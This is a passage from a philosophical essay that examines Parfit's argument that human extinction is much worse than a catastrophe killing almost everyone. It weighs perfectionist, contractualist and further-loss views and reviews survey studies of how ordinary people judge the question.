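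Hurka prefers something closer to an average, which can make the argument count against survival. The minor future in the table contains nothing bad, but it lowers the average from 10 to 8.1. The survivors of a 99 percent war would start with several such centuries, with little time for mathematics or music. If we take an average, these centuries would count in favour of extinction unless people later achieved well above the old level.

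Parfit also writes of "further achievements" and a "continued advance", which suggests that progress itself has value. Knutzen develops this idea from Bennett's remark, and distinguishes activities worth continuing from projects worth completing. Science is a project because it has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and we can get closer to it. But a project can end, and Knutzen imagines humanity a million years from now, when no further significant developments are possible. People still have friends, make art and think about the quantum world, and their lives are full of meaning. On this view, extinction at that point would not cut short any progress.

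### Whether the heights lie ahead

Step 3 is most plausible for science, where each generation starts from what the last one knew. Even there, progress may slow or stop, because nature may be only partly comprehensible or human minds too limited. If each century closed one percent of the remaining gap between what people understand and the most they could ever understand, they would make 99 percent of the possible progress in about 46,000 years, less than a twenty-thousandth of Parfit's billion years.

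Mathematicians could never run out of theorems to prove, but this does not show that they will always find greater ones. Hurka also holds that the first instance of an achievement, such as climbing a particular mountain or proving a particular theorem, is worth the most, and that repetitions are eventually worth nothing. Mogensen points out that on this principle humanity's achievements must decline in the long run unless the supply of possible ones is very large.

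Art may not progress at all. After seeing the Lascaux cave paintings, Picasso is supposed to have said, "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years." Knutzen assumes that art has no goal, so we can ask whether it is worth continuing but not whether it is worth completing.

Parfit's argument does not require artists to learn from their predecessors, however. Suppose that every century is equally likely to produce the greatest work of all time. With 50 centuries behind us and *m* to come, the chance that the greatest work lies ahead is m/(50 + m). It is one half if civilization lasts another 5,000 years, 99.5 percent if it lasts a million, and practically certain if it lasts a billion. The last 999 million years therefore barely raise the chance. They would also produce few works that surpass all earlier ones. On the same assumptions, artists would produce such a work about 12 times in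 a billion years, including about three times in the first 100,000.

The argument is weaker if humanity's future is very short. At the extinction risk of 20 percent per century that Thorstad uses, the chance that the greatest work is still to come is only about 7 percent, though it should be somewhat higher because more people are alive now than in ancient times. The argument therefore requires thousands of years, or at least a few more centuries of rapid discovery, but not a billion years.

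Parfit's case for future progress in ethics relied on the decline of religion, which he thought had held back moral reasoning. Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics?*, doubts this. Orthodox Western Christianity taught that human reason could recognise the good independently, and Catholic ethics took much of its content from Aristotle. People without religion also disagree with one another about life and death, justice and equality. Hardly anyone now defends slavery, but the ancient world was just as united in accepting it, so people do not agree more than they did. Physicists can test their theories, but Rosen asks how we could tell whose moral intuitions are clouded.

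These are good reasons to doubt that everyone will come to agree in ethics, but Parfit said only that it was not irrational to hope for this. Step 3 requires progress, which is possible without more agreement. Rosen accepts that the change of mind about slavery was a huge moral improvement.

### A just community

Unlike a symphony or a proof, a wholly just community cannot be surpassed, because no community could be more just. It also cannot be finished and then kept in a library, because people would have to keep it just in every generation.

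The prospect of a more just world may not be a reason to want humanity to continue. Knutzen observes that making sure nobody goes hungry may be more important than sending another probe into space, but that only the probe could be a reason to keep the human story going. We ought to feed people who exist, but that does not give us a reason to ensure that there are people to feed. Mogensen goes further and suggests that the value of justice may lie in the absence of injustice, in which case extinction would secure it completely.

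Parfit could answer that he admires the struggle itself. He writes of "higher achievements in the struggle for a wholly just world-wide community", and abolishing slavery took courage and thought. But this achievement requires past injustice, so a world that had always been just would lack something valuable. Few people who work for justice would accept that. Justice therefore adds less to the argument than science and art do, although it is the only one of Parfit's three goods that concerns how everyone lives.

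### What the smaller war would destroy

Achievements depend on teachers, instruments, laboratories and audiences as well as talent. Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts many lifetimes and notes that individual scientists rely on intellectual networks, institutions and the labour of other people. If 99 percent of people died at random, a subject that only 50 people understood would have about a 60 percent chance of losing all of them. With 500 experts, the chance would be less than one percent. A real war would probably do more damage, since experts tend to live near one another in cities.

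How much this matters again depends on what makes the achievements valuable. If what counts is how far science eventually gets, the survivors' descendants would lose only time, since they could rediscover the same laws of nature. They could also compose great music without recovering the tradition that produced Bach. But Bennett hoped that people would complete the endeavours they had begun. If nobody after the war could read the old mathematics, a new civilization might be just as brilliant without continuing any of those endeavours.

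The earlier calculation still applies if we replace the value of later history with *H*, the value of all the higher achievements to come. *W* is still the value of the remaining lives of everyone now alive, and *q* the share of the future that the 99 percent war leaves. The difference between 99 percent death and extinction is greater than the difference between peace and 99 percent death only if (2q − 1)H is more than 0.98W. If q is 0.9, H must be more than 1.2 times W for the difference to be greater, and about 12 times W for it to be five times as great.

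### Achievements against deaths

A utilitarian can show that later happiness is worth millions of times W by counting the people who would live, but counting does not determine how large H is. Parfit gives no other reason to think that H exceeds W.

Step 1 says that the mere sum of happiness has little value. This makes W small, and H easily larger, only if death is bad just because it reduces that sum. But then the deaths of 4.7 billion people would matter little, which is a terrible thing to believe. Most people who love art and science would say that each of these deaths is a tragedy for the person who dies, whatever its effect on the total. I think they would be right, so W is very large, and they still have to explain why H is larger.

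Their claim also has a consequence that Parfit does not mention. A 99 percent war followed by a full recovery destroys 0.99W but keeps H, whereas a peaceful future in which people live happily but never surpass what they have already achieved keeps W but loses H. If we leave aside the happiness of later generations, which has little value by step 1, the war is better whenever H is greater than 0.99W. When recovery is certain, Parfit's ranking requires H to be greater than 0.98W, which is almost the same condition. So anyone who accepts the ranking for this reason must also think it better for 4.7 billion people to die and for science and art to reach new heights later than for everyone to live in peace with the science and art we have.

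Many people will reject step 6 when they see this, but they can still think that future achievements matter. Knutzen claims only that such achievements have some independent weight, even if welfare considerations almost always outweigh it. That weight makes extinction worse than the deaths alone would, but it does not make the difference between 99 percent death and extinction greater than the difference between peace and 99 percent death.

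### The charge of elitism

On this argument, the value of history depends mainly on what a few exceptional people do, and everyone else seems to matter mostly for supporting them. A society that kept millions in poverty to pay for one great school of painters might then have a better history than a comfortable society with ordinary painters.

One reply is that achievements belong to more people than the charge assumes. The whole team wins a relay race although only one runner crosses the finish line, and Knutzen thinks that people who contribute to science share in its success in the same way. This reply fits teachers and laboratory technicians better than it fits people who stay poor so that others can paint.

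The best reply is in Parfit's late paper *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016). He says that people who care greatly about the quality of life are perfectionists but need not be elitists, by which he means people whose main concern is how well the most fortunate fare. Besides art and science, his list of the best things in life includes deep love and friendship, bringing up children well, and being a morally good person, most of which are open to almost everyone.

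The reply works, but it changes the argument. Few people think that the greatest friendships or the best parents are still to come. If the best things include these, step 3 no longer explains why the future matters so much. The future would have to matter because many more people would have such friendships and parents.

Part of the charge still stands. Parfit imagines a world in which some people have lives at level 200 and a million times as many have lives at level 1. In a second world, the same total number of people all live at level 2. The second world has nearly twice as much well-being and no inequality, but no art, science, deep love or moral goodness. Parfit thinks the second world is worse, but adds that we might still have a duty to choose it for the sake of the people who would be better off.

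McMahan had seen this difficulty in 1981 in Jonathan Glover's similar suggestion that no number of extra lives can make up for the loss of certain valuable qualities. To resist the Repugnant Conclusion fully, Glover would have to protect those qualities for some people at the expense of total welfare, average welfare, equality and the worst off. If he protected only a modest level of quality, a weaker form of the conclusion would return.

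### Whether the 2016 paper joins the two arguments

Parfit had already proposed a form of perfectionism in *Overpopulation and the quality of life* (1986), two years after *Reasons and Persons*. In the 2016 paper he makes two claims that Beard and Kaczmarek later used to reconstruct Theory X: the value of extra lives worth living does not diminish, but enough excellent lives are better than any number of much less good ones. He supports the second claim by considering a single life, where he believes that one of the best adult lives is better than a life of any length that contains only the pleasures of a baby who never develops.

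This brings the two arguments of 1984 closer together. More people make the future better, as the utilitarians say, and some goods matter more than any amount of lesser pleasure, as those who value art and science say. But Parfit now counts good lives instead of great works, and the paper does not discuss extinction. On the combined view, it is enough that a great many later people have the best things in life, even if none of them surpasses Bach. The case for Parfit's ranking therefore depends again on how many people there will be.

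The paper is also relevant to comparing achievements with deaths. Parfit asks whether Einstein or Bach achieved more. The question makes sense, since we can say that Bach was a greater genius than many bad scientists, but Einstein and Bach were at most *imprecisely equal*. Parfit means that neither was greater, and that this could still be true if one of them had been slightly better or worse. He argues that goodness does not correspond to positions on a line, though we can still speak of differences in value.

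That fits the three-outcome passage, which is only about which of two differences is greater. But it does not help the lovers of art and science prove step 6. Future symphonies and billions of early deaths are even less alike than music and physics. If adding one more masterpiece would not settle which loss is greater, the two losses may also be imprecisely equal, in which case neither is greater.

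Suffering is a further problem for the argument from achievements. According to the abstract of *Perfectionism and the Repugnant Conclusion*, a life may contain the best things and still be barely worth living if it also contains enough pain or frustration. Parfit mentions such lives but sets them aside. The first four steps of the argument also leave out suffering, since a future full of great science and terrible misery would satisfy all of them. To call that future good, one would also have to show that the misery does not outweigh the science.

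### What the argument shares with the argument from happiness

People who value art and science can make this argument without assuming large populations or accepting the total view, and they need only a small part of the billion years. Unlike utilitarians, however, they need to claim that the greatest achievements lie ahead and that these achievements are worth more than the lives of almost everyone now alive.

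Both arguments work only if the survivors of the 99 percent war would recover most of what would otherwise be lost. They also depend on the assumptions that a good does not matter less because it comes later, that future suffering will not outweigh future good, and that no other species would replace us. The last assumption may be more doubtful for science than for happiness, since another intelligent species could discover the same laws of nature.

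Parfit says that two very different groups accept his ranking. Their agreement supports the ranking less than it seems to, because both groups would be wrong for the same reason if survivors were unlikely to recover or if the future were likely to be miserable.

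## Whether extinction is bad apart from the deaths

Everyone now alive will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. Mogensen uses this fact to show that deaths cannot be all that people have in mind when they call extinction a tragedy. The main difference extinction makes is that nobody outlives them. Some philosophers think this difference has no importance of its own. Others think it matters a great deal, but for reasons other than the happiness and achievements that Parfit wrote about in 1984.

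### A thousand years without children

Nuclear war is a poor test of whether extinction is bad apart from the deaths, because everyone agrees that the killing is terrible. Parfit later offered a better test in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), which he submitted to a journal the day before he died. He supposes that we discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when these people die. Parfit asks whether this would be bad and whether we would have acted wrongly.

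Nobody in this case kills or coerces anyone, nobody dies early, and our judgment of it doesn't depend on whether the survivors of a war would recover. Schell's sterilizing substance would also end human history without shortening any lives, but it would sterilize people against their will, which is objectionable in itself.

The test still doesn't fully isolate the badness of extinction, because it also gives everyone more than nine hundred extra years of life. Anyone who finds the outcome bad must think the lost future outweighs this huge benefit. But someone who finds it acceptable may do so only because of the long lives.

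Parfit answers that the absence of future people would be "likely to be very much worse", given what our successors could achieve in the next million or billion years. In a talk based on the same material, he dropped "likely" and said it would be very bad. He had been more cautious in 2011, when, as Mogensen notes, he wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

Parfit has a harder time showing that we would act wrongly. The philosopher David Boonin accepts that an outcome can be much worse without being worse for anyone, but denies that an act can be wrong if it is worse for no one. Parfit replies that it is wrong to make things go much worse if we could have done something else that was worse for nobody, violated no rights and had no other moral flaw. But in the thousand-year case, the alternative is worse for everyone now alive, because they would have to give up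 nine centuries of life. So Parfit's principle does not apply, and we can agree with him that the outcome would be very much worse without agreeing that choosing it would be wrong.

### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres separates *going extinct*, the process by which people die out, from *being extinct*, the state of the world afterwards. On *equivalence views*, extinction is exactly as bad as going extinct. On *further-loss views*, the absence of people afterwards is an additional loss. On *pro-extinctionist views*, that absence is better than humanity's continued existence.

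| View | A war kills everyone | Everyone chooses a long, childless life |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Bad because of the suffering and deaths | Not bad |
| Further loss | Bad because of the suffering and deaths, and worse because nobody comes after | Bad, unless the long lives make up for the loss |
| Pro-extinctionist | Bad because of the suffering and deaths, though humanity's absence is an improvement | Better than continuing as we are |

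Few pro-extinctionists want anyone to kill people. Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if it comes about because people stop having children.

Torres, who holds an equivalence view, imagines a catastrophe that grows worse as its death toll rises over a week. When the toll reaches 100 percent, the badness levels off on an equivalence view but jumps on a further-loss view. An equivalence view therefore agrees with the ranking Parfit attributed to most people, in which the difference between peace and 99 percent death is far greater than the difference between 99 percent death and extinction.

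Even if the survivors of the smaller war are certain to recover, a further loss makes the second difference greater than the first only if it exceeds 0.98*W*, where *W* is again the value of the remaining lives of everyone now alive. That is nearly as great as the loss from all the deaths in the smaller war. For the second difference to be ten times the first, the further loss must be about 9.9*W*. So someone can believe in a further loss and still side with the majority against Parfit.

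The usual reason for an equivalence view is that once everyone has gone, there is nobody for whom humanity's absence could be bad. In his talk, Parfit attacks the idea behind this, that we should look only at people who exist in both of the outcomes we are comparing. Consider three outcomes:

- Mary lives to 70 and Kate to 50;
- Kate lives to 60 and Ruth to 20;
- Ruth lives to 30 and Jill to 10.

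Kate does better in the second outcome than in the first, and Ruth does better in the third than in the second. If we ignore everyone else, we must prefer 80 years of life to 120, and 40 to 80. This is surely a mistake, so it matters how well people live even if they exist in only one outcome. But each of these outcomes contains two people, so someone can accept this conclusion and still deny that it is bad if nobody exists at all.

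Equivalence views also face a question about painless killing. If everyone died instantly and without warning, nobody would suffer. Someone who agrees with Epicurus that death harms nobody would have to say that nothing bad had happened. Most people would answer that each victim lost the good years they would have had. On an equivalence view, this loss counts, but it can only happen to someone who has lived.

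### Complaints from nobody

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns approaches the question from *contractualism*, the theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. The objection must rest on how the principle would affect that person. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- millions of people would never be born;
- the world would lose rational life and civilization;
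- existing people would suffer pain or death;
- existing people would suffer psychologically.

She argues that only the last two can count. People who never exist cannot object, and the loss of civilization does not in itself burden anyone in particular. If everyone freely chose the thousand-year life and was content with it, no one would have a complaint.

This conclusion is compatible with Parfit's ranking of the three outcomes. Contractualism is a theory about which acts are wrong, so a contractualist could agree that extinction would be by far the worst outcome. Finneron-Burns's argument makes it harder to infer from that ranking that we have a duty to prevent extinction for the sake of people who would otherwise never live.

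Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in contractualism itself rules out "existential" claims, the claims of possible people to come into existence. They draw on Parfit's idea that causing someone to exist can benefit that person. If that is right, a possible person might have a complaint.

This is the best reply to Finneron-Burns on her own terms, but it would not give Parfit what he needs. Contractualists usually compare complaints one person at a time rather than adding them up. In the thousand-year case, a possible person could claim perhaps 80 years of life, while a living person could object to losing more than 900. If complaints are measured in years of life, the living person's is much stronger, however many possible people there are. A contractualist who accepted existential claims could therefore still permit the long, childless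 lives. She also could not appeal to *how many* people would never live to show that extinction is very much worse.

### An end that must come sometime

Humanity will die out eventually whatever we do. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) asks why it should matter, from an impartial point of view, whether this happens sooner or later. Some generation has to be the last, with nobody to carry on its work. Since such evils will happen sometime, Lenman says, it makes "no very obvious difference" from an impersonal standpoint when they happen. He thinks it is reasonable for people to want successors, but in the way that it is reasonable to want children. He compares our dismay at the thought of imminent extinction to that of a couple who learn that they cannot conceive.

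In *A good exit*, Handfield supports Lenman's premise with cosmology. The stars will go out, and the universe will become cold and dark. No serious theory about its fate implies that our species could last forever, so the alternative to extinction is always a later extinction.

Lenman is right that every possible history contains one last generation, but this does not show that the people who would live between an early end and a late one add no value. Each person's death is inevitable too, and it is still usually worse to die at 20 than at 80, because of the years in between. To conclude that the additional people add no value, Lenman has to assume that extra good lives do not make the world better, which Parfit's utilitarians deny.

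Handfield also finds that the misfortunes do not quite cancel out. Putting off the end by a few generations spares the people who would otherwise have been last. The people who are last instead cannot complain about the delay, because without it they would never have existed. So there is always some reason to continue for the sake of people who will exist either way. But this reason is limited by what one or a few generations stand to lose, so it cannot make the second difference very much greater than the first.

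### What the living would lose

Samuel Scheffler thinks that these losses to the living go much deeper than we realize. In *The Afterlife* (2012), a pair of lectures, he uses the title word to mean the lives of other people after we die. He asks us to imagine living a normal lifespan, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. Few people would be indifferent because they would not be there to see it, or would weigh the end of love and creativity against the end of torture and genocide before deciding whether to be upset.

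Scheffler suggests that much of what we do would also seem less worth doing. Cancer research is his main example. A cure may be a long way off, and most of its value lies in how it would benefit many people over many years. The same is true of much other science, of political reform and of environmental protection. In the 1980s, McMahan had given a similar reason for caring about future generations, but Scheffler made it the centre of his account.

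The asteroid kills people we love, and that alone explains much of the horror. Scheffler therefore also uses the infertile world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where people live out their lives but no more children are born, and many lose interest in ordinary activities. He contrasts this with our calm about the fact that everyone now alive will soon be dead. He concludes that the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love.

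If he were right, this would be close to Parfit's ranking. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, argues that the inference is a fallacy. Someone crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water can manage on the oranges if the apples go bad, but will die if the oranges then go bad too. It doesn't follow that oranges matter more than apples, since the fruit could have gone bad in the opposite order. People in the infertile world likewise face two losses together, their own deaths and the absence of successors, so their despair doesn't show which loss is worse.

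Hiller suggests that a fairer test is whether we would give up future generations to go on living ourselves for as long as humanity would have lasted, and thinks there is reason to believe we would. Parfit's thousand-year case is a modest version of this exchange. Parfit only stipulates that everyone accepts it, but the stipulation does not seem absurd.

The novel is also doubtful evidence. Hiller points out that James's characters hoard goods partly because no younger people will look after them when they are old, which is an ordinary selfish worry. Susan Wolf, in her reply to Scheffler, argues that people who knew they were the last could still find value in their lives.

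Even if Scheffler is right about how much we depend on successors, the loss he describes is limited. Suppose that people are on average halfway through their lives, so that their past years and their remaining years are each worth W in total. If having no successors took *all* the value out of the past years, extinction would destroy a further W. The second difference would then be 1.01W and the first 0.99W, which are nearly equal.

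We could raise the ceiling by counting people who are already dead. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, describes a later argument by Kaczmarek and Beard that letting humanity end would wrong the past people who made grave sacrifices for the long-term future. This may be partly right. But many of those sacrifices have already succeeded, since we are among the people they were meant to benefit, and it is hard to believe that past generations' efforts were worthwhile only if humanity lasts another billion years.

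Scheffler would probably reject the arithmetic altogether. He denies that we care only that the best consequences come about. His account can explain why the thought of extinction appals us without showing that extinction is many times worse than the deaths of nearly everyone.

### Humanity as something to preserve

Johann Frick thinks extinction would be bad even apart from any deaths because humanity is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art, natural wonders and cultures are. The right response to such things is to want them to survive, which is different from wanting more of them. Someone who loves a language can hope that people will always speak it without thinking it would be better if ten times as many did. Frick can therefore regret the end of history in the thousand-year case without saying that we ought to create as many happy people as possible. He adds that we have reason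 to want humanity to survive "in a flourishing state", and that this reason may no longer apply if future lives would be very bad.

This value fits Parfit's comparison well, since humanity survives the 99 percent war if people recover, but does not survive extinction. The fit depends on what "humanity" means, because if it meant the people now alive, the 99 percent war would already destroy almost all of it. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns doubts that most people, when pressed, use the word in that sense. They seem to mean something almost like a corporate entity that is independent of its members, as a nation can outlive its citizens.

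Frick's reason may also cover only a small part of the future. Mogensen observes that people who want to conserve humanity as an existing thing of value will naturally count only descendants whose minds and bodies resemble ours. After a few million years, there may be no such descendants. If so, most of Parfit's billion years would add little to what we would lose through extinction.

Frick's strongest critic is Fanciullo, who argues that giving humanity any value beyond the welfare of its members creates a problem. Fanciullo expects even Frick to prefer extinction to a future in which everyone's life is barely not worth living. But if these lives were improved one at a time until all of them were barely worth living, survival would be better. Fanciullo asks at what point in this sequence survival becomes better than extinction.

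If only welfare counts, survival is better than extinction only when the good in these lives exceeds the bad. If humanity's survival also has value in itself, it can be better even when the bad exceeds the good, as long as the difference is smaller than that value. Suppose that a trillion people will live, each one unit above or below the level at which life is worth living, and that humanity's survival is worth 10 billion units in itself. Survival is then better even if 504 billion people have bad lives and only 496 billion have good ones, because the net loss in welfare is 8 billion units. Frick could avoid this by saying that humanity's own value counts only when lives are good on balance, but Fanciullo considers such restrictions arbitrary.

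They are not obviously arbitrary. We may value a marriage for its own sake and still think it not worth saving if the couple make each other miserable. But Fanciullo's argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use Frick's idea to defend Parfit's ranking. For the ranking to hold when recovery is certain and nothing else adds to the further loss, humanity's own value must exceed 0.98W. Either that value can make up for future misery nearly as bad as all the deaths in the smaller war, or it vanishes at some threshold, so that slightly worsening one person's life could eliminate it entirely. Frick's argument is much easier to accept if humanity's value is smaller, but a smaller value makes extinction worse than the deaths alone would without making the second difference the greater one.

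Fanciullo concludes that we should explain the badness of extinction by the welfare of future lives alone. According to an abstract posted by Queen's University, Owen Clifton objects that this fails to explain why losing a utopia would be terrible but losing a dystopia would not, since a dystopia might contain more net happiness, for instance by having many more people. Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity can explain the difference instead.

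### When an earlier end might be better

Anyone who thinks extinction is bad because of lost value must accept that a large enough gain could make up for it. In *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* (2015), Da Silva argues that hastening extinction could be better in the right circumstances, even if many generations with lives worth living would then never exist.

If Parfit's long-lived people, for example, number eight billion and each have a thousand more years, they will have eight trillion years of life between them, as many as a steady population of eight billion with ordinary lifespans would have in a thousand years. If all years are equally good, their choice to have no children is a loss only if humanity would otherwise have lasted more than a thousand years. If it would have lasted a billion years, the ordinary future would contain a million times as many years of life. But at the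 risk of 20 percent per century that Thorstad uses in his examples, humanity could expect only four or five more centuries, and the childless choice would be an improvement, provided that the long-lived people were themselves safe from whatever threatened everyone else.

So the total view does not settle the thousand-year case by itself. Parfit's verdict also depends on a long expected future, and he does not say in the paper how likely that is.

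Other arguments for an earlier end appeal to suffering. Mogensen cites Todd May, who thinks we should take seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable because people torment so many animals and will probably go on doing so. May's argument depends on our continuing to treat animals this way, which could change.

Handfield assumes only that it is better for people to exist if all of them live well enough, and better for them not to exist if all of their lives are wretched enough, not that anyone is cruel. The longer the species lasts, the more likely it is that the lives still to come will be wretched. Suppose that conditions are getting worse, and that the last five centuries would be worth 30, 20, 10, −10 and −20 units. Carrying on to the end would add 30 units to the value of history, while stopping after three centuries would add 60.

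The people of the third century would then be the last generation, and would lose whatever in their lives depends on having successors. Handfield thinks our descendants may well face this conflict between strong reasons to continue for their own sake and an impartial duty to have no children. Parfit could accept this, because he compared extinction now with the whole future, which can be very good even if it would be better without its last few centuries.

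## What people say when they are asked

For 35 years, nobody tested Parfit's guess that most people would find the first difference greater. Then three Oxford researchers put a version of the comparison to the public. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports that Parfit was right about the answer most people give at first, but that many people answered differently when the question mentioned the long-term future.

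### The experiment

The researchers asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst. The first was "There is no catastrophe", the second was "There is a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population", and the third was the same as the second but with 100% instead of 80%. The researchers then asked only those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last which difference was greater "in terms of badness".

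The researchers made three changes to Parfit's wording. They dropped "peace" because people have pleasant associations with the word, and "nuclear war" because they saw no reason to specify the catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll from 99 to 80 percent, to make it more believable that humanity could recover. This last change matters most, because it makes recovery more likely and means the first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second, instead of 99 times as many. Both effects make the second difference easier to choose, so Parfit's own wording would probably have produced an even larger majority for the first.

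In the two main samples, 1,251 British and 855 American adults recruited online, each person saw one of five versions:

- the basic version, with the wording above;
- a version in which the catastrophe kills 80 or 100 percent of the world's zebras;
- a version in which it leaves 80 or 100 percent of people unable to have children, but kills nobody;
- the basic version with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences;
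- a version in which humanity, if it survives, has a very long and extremely good future.

The researchers also gave the first and last versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows what percentage of those who reached the question about the two differences judged the second greater.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
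|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

These percentages leave out people who did not rank the outcomes as expected. In the basic version, that was 44 of the 257 British participants and 34 of the 99 students. If we count everyone, 19 percent of the British participants and 24 percent of the students chose the second difference, so the gap between the two groups is smaller.

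When an audience member asked about the people who gave unexpected rankings after a 2018 talk, *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert (2018) answered that online surveys always produce some responses that are hard to understand. But carelessness cannot be the whole explanation, because when the question promised a very good future, only 15 of 97 students gave an unexpected ranking, less than half the earlier rate. Some people who gave unexpected rankings may have doubted that human survival was a good thing, and the researchers did not ask them the second question.

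### Victims, recovery and the quality of the future

The zebra and sterilization versions test whether people choose the first difference because they feel strongly for the victims. The researchers expected people to feel less for a dead zebra than for a dead human, and less for someone who cannot have children than for someone who dies. More people chose the second difference in both versions, though the increase among Americans in the sterilization version, from 19 to 29 percent, was not statistically significant.

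Other explanations are possible. People are used to thinking of zebras as a species to conserve, and may value the survival of the species more than the lives of its members. In the sterilization version, recovery is also much easier, because more than a billion people can still have children and nothing has destroyed their cities or farms. More people may have chosen the second difference partly because they were more confident of recovery, and not only because they were less concerned for victims.

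The first difference was still the more common answer in the sterilization version, chosen by 53 percent of the British participants and 71 percent of the Americans. This is more surprising, because nobody dies in the catastrophe and only universal sterility ends human history. Perhaps these participants were still counting victims, since four times as many people lose the chance to have children in the first step as in the second.

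The reminder told people that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed many and still have a long future, but that extinction would leave no future at all. Schubert said in his talk that this added no new information and only pointed out what people could have worked out for themselves. If so, many people who see the basic version don't think about the long term, and would give it weight if they did. But someone who had assumed that civilization would never recover from losing 80 percent of people might have taken the reminder as a hint that it would.

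The last version gave people new information as well as directing their attention. In it, humanity returns to its original size after the smaller catastrophe and then lives for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. Schubert took the large effect as evidence that people doubt both recovery and the quality of the future. The experiment can't show how much each doubt matters, because this version removes both at once. A version that guaranteed recovery but left the quality of the future open would have separated their effects.

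In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans by Schubert and his colleagues, the average participant expected the future to be roughly as good as the present. Participants who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse, and the correlation was fairly strong (0.51). Judgments of how bad extinction would be correlated less strongly (0.22) with the belief that an extra happy person makes the world better. Expectations about the future may therefore explain more of the disagreement about extinction than population ethics does, though neither correlation establishes causation.

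Schubert called such pessimism good news in a sense, since it is easier to inform people about facts than to change a deep moral conviction. But that applies only to known facts, such as the past economic growth he showed the audience. Nobody knows that the next million years will go well, so nobody can simply inform the public that they will.

Even in the last version, 23 percent of the British participants and 33 percent of the Americans chose the first difference. Some were probably inattentive, but others may believe that the deaths of billions matter more than any future, however long and happy.

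### More reflective people and people who work on extinction

Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In both countries, people who did better on it were modestly more likely to choose the second difference. The paper gives odds ratios of 1.6 for the British sample and 1.2 for the American one, but the 1.6 looks like a misprint for 1.16, since the coefficient printed beside it, 0.15, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.16.

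Schubert and colleagues found that people who did well on trick puzzles were more likely to share Parfit's view, and suggest that deliberate thought may lead people to it and intuition away from it. But they calculated this result across all five versions of the question, two of which contained extra text about the future. People who do well on trick puzzles may just read such text more carefully.

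The participants also filled in a questionnaire on utilitarian attitudes. It measures impartial concern for everyone's welfare separately from willingness to harm some people for the greater good. The researchers report the results in the paper's supplement and draw no conclusion from them in the article.

Among the people who put existential risk first, 24 of the 28 who answered the second question in the basic version chose the second difference. The researchers infer that this judgment may be a key motive for working on the problem, but it could equally be a result of that work. They recruited these participants through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, where many would already have come across Parfit's argument.

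### Whether the common answer is a mistake

The experiment shows what people believe, which does not settle how bad the outcomes would be. In the basic British version, 77 percent chose the first difference, and when participants were promised a very good future, 77 percent chose the second. Neither result establishes whether Parfit was right.

The common answer may also be reasonable. Someone who thinks civilization would probably never recover from the smaller catastrophe should choose the first difference even on the total view, as the earlier arithmetic shows. Someone who holds, as Torres does, that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and deaths involved should choose it too.

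A person can side with the majority and still believe that the lost future is a terrible further loss, so the majority's answer does not show that people see nothing special in extinction. The researchers, however, say that a participant finds extinction "uniquely bad" only if he or she judges the second difference to be greater.

In a blog post about the paper, Schubert (2019) writes that research of this kind might reveal "potential biases to correct for". The paper refers to people neglecting long-term consequences and struggling to think clearly about their own extinction. According to the BPS, Britain's professional body for psychologists, people disagreed with Parfit until the study forced them beyond their "gut feeling".

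Schubert's milder claim, that the judgment "wasn't particularly stable", is well supported. The reminder raised the share who chose the second difference by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States. "Bias" is a stronger claim, because it implies that people move towards the right answer when they think harder. The study did not show even that they move in one direction. For that, the researchers would have needed a reminder on the other side, such as a description of what the catastrophe is like for its victims. Someone in Schubert's audience suggested roughly this, and he said the researchers had not considered it. If such a reminder had moved people back towards the first difference, the study would have shown that people are suggestible about a question they have rarely considered. The researchers also compared different groups, so they never observed anyone changing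 their mind.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked in an online comment whether the version with the very good future was "a bit like leading the witness". The comment was based on only a quick skim of the paper, but the worry is fair. Schubert had already said in his talk that the manipulation was very strong and that a weaker one might have persuaded fewer people. The Unjournal also doubted that people who take online surveys represent the general public.

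The researchers are more careful about policy. They say governments should arguably invest much more in preventing extinction if it is uniquely bad, but they leave open whether it is.

### Preventing extinction compared with other aims

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how much priority people would give to preventing extinction. Of 185 Americans asked about it on its own, 63 percent agreed that it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But another 251 Americans, who had to rank eight aims, put it sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Their rankings of extinction varied more than their rankings of any other aim.

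About two thirds of these Americans thought extinction within the next century would be bad, and most of the rest thought it neither good nor bad. The results were similar among 143 people in China. The median American in the first survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent and thought the chance would have to be 30 percent for preventing extinction to become the top priority. The Chinese medians were 15 and 40 percent.

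Thresholds this high would be too high even if only the living counted, so they don't show that people care little about future generations. Suppose we would make it our top priority to save a city of a million people from certain destruction. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people, so, going by deaths alone, a one-in-8,000 chance of extinction should be enough to give preventing it the same priority. Coleman and his colleagues had some participants think about a risk to such a city first. Those participants' median threshold for extinction was still 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent for people who had not considered the city.

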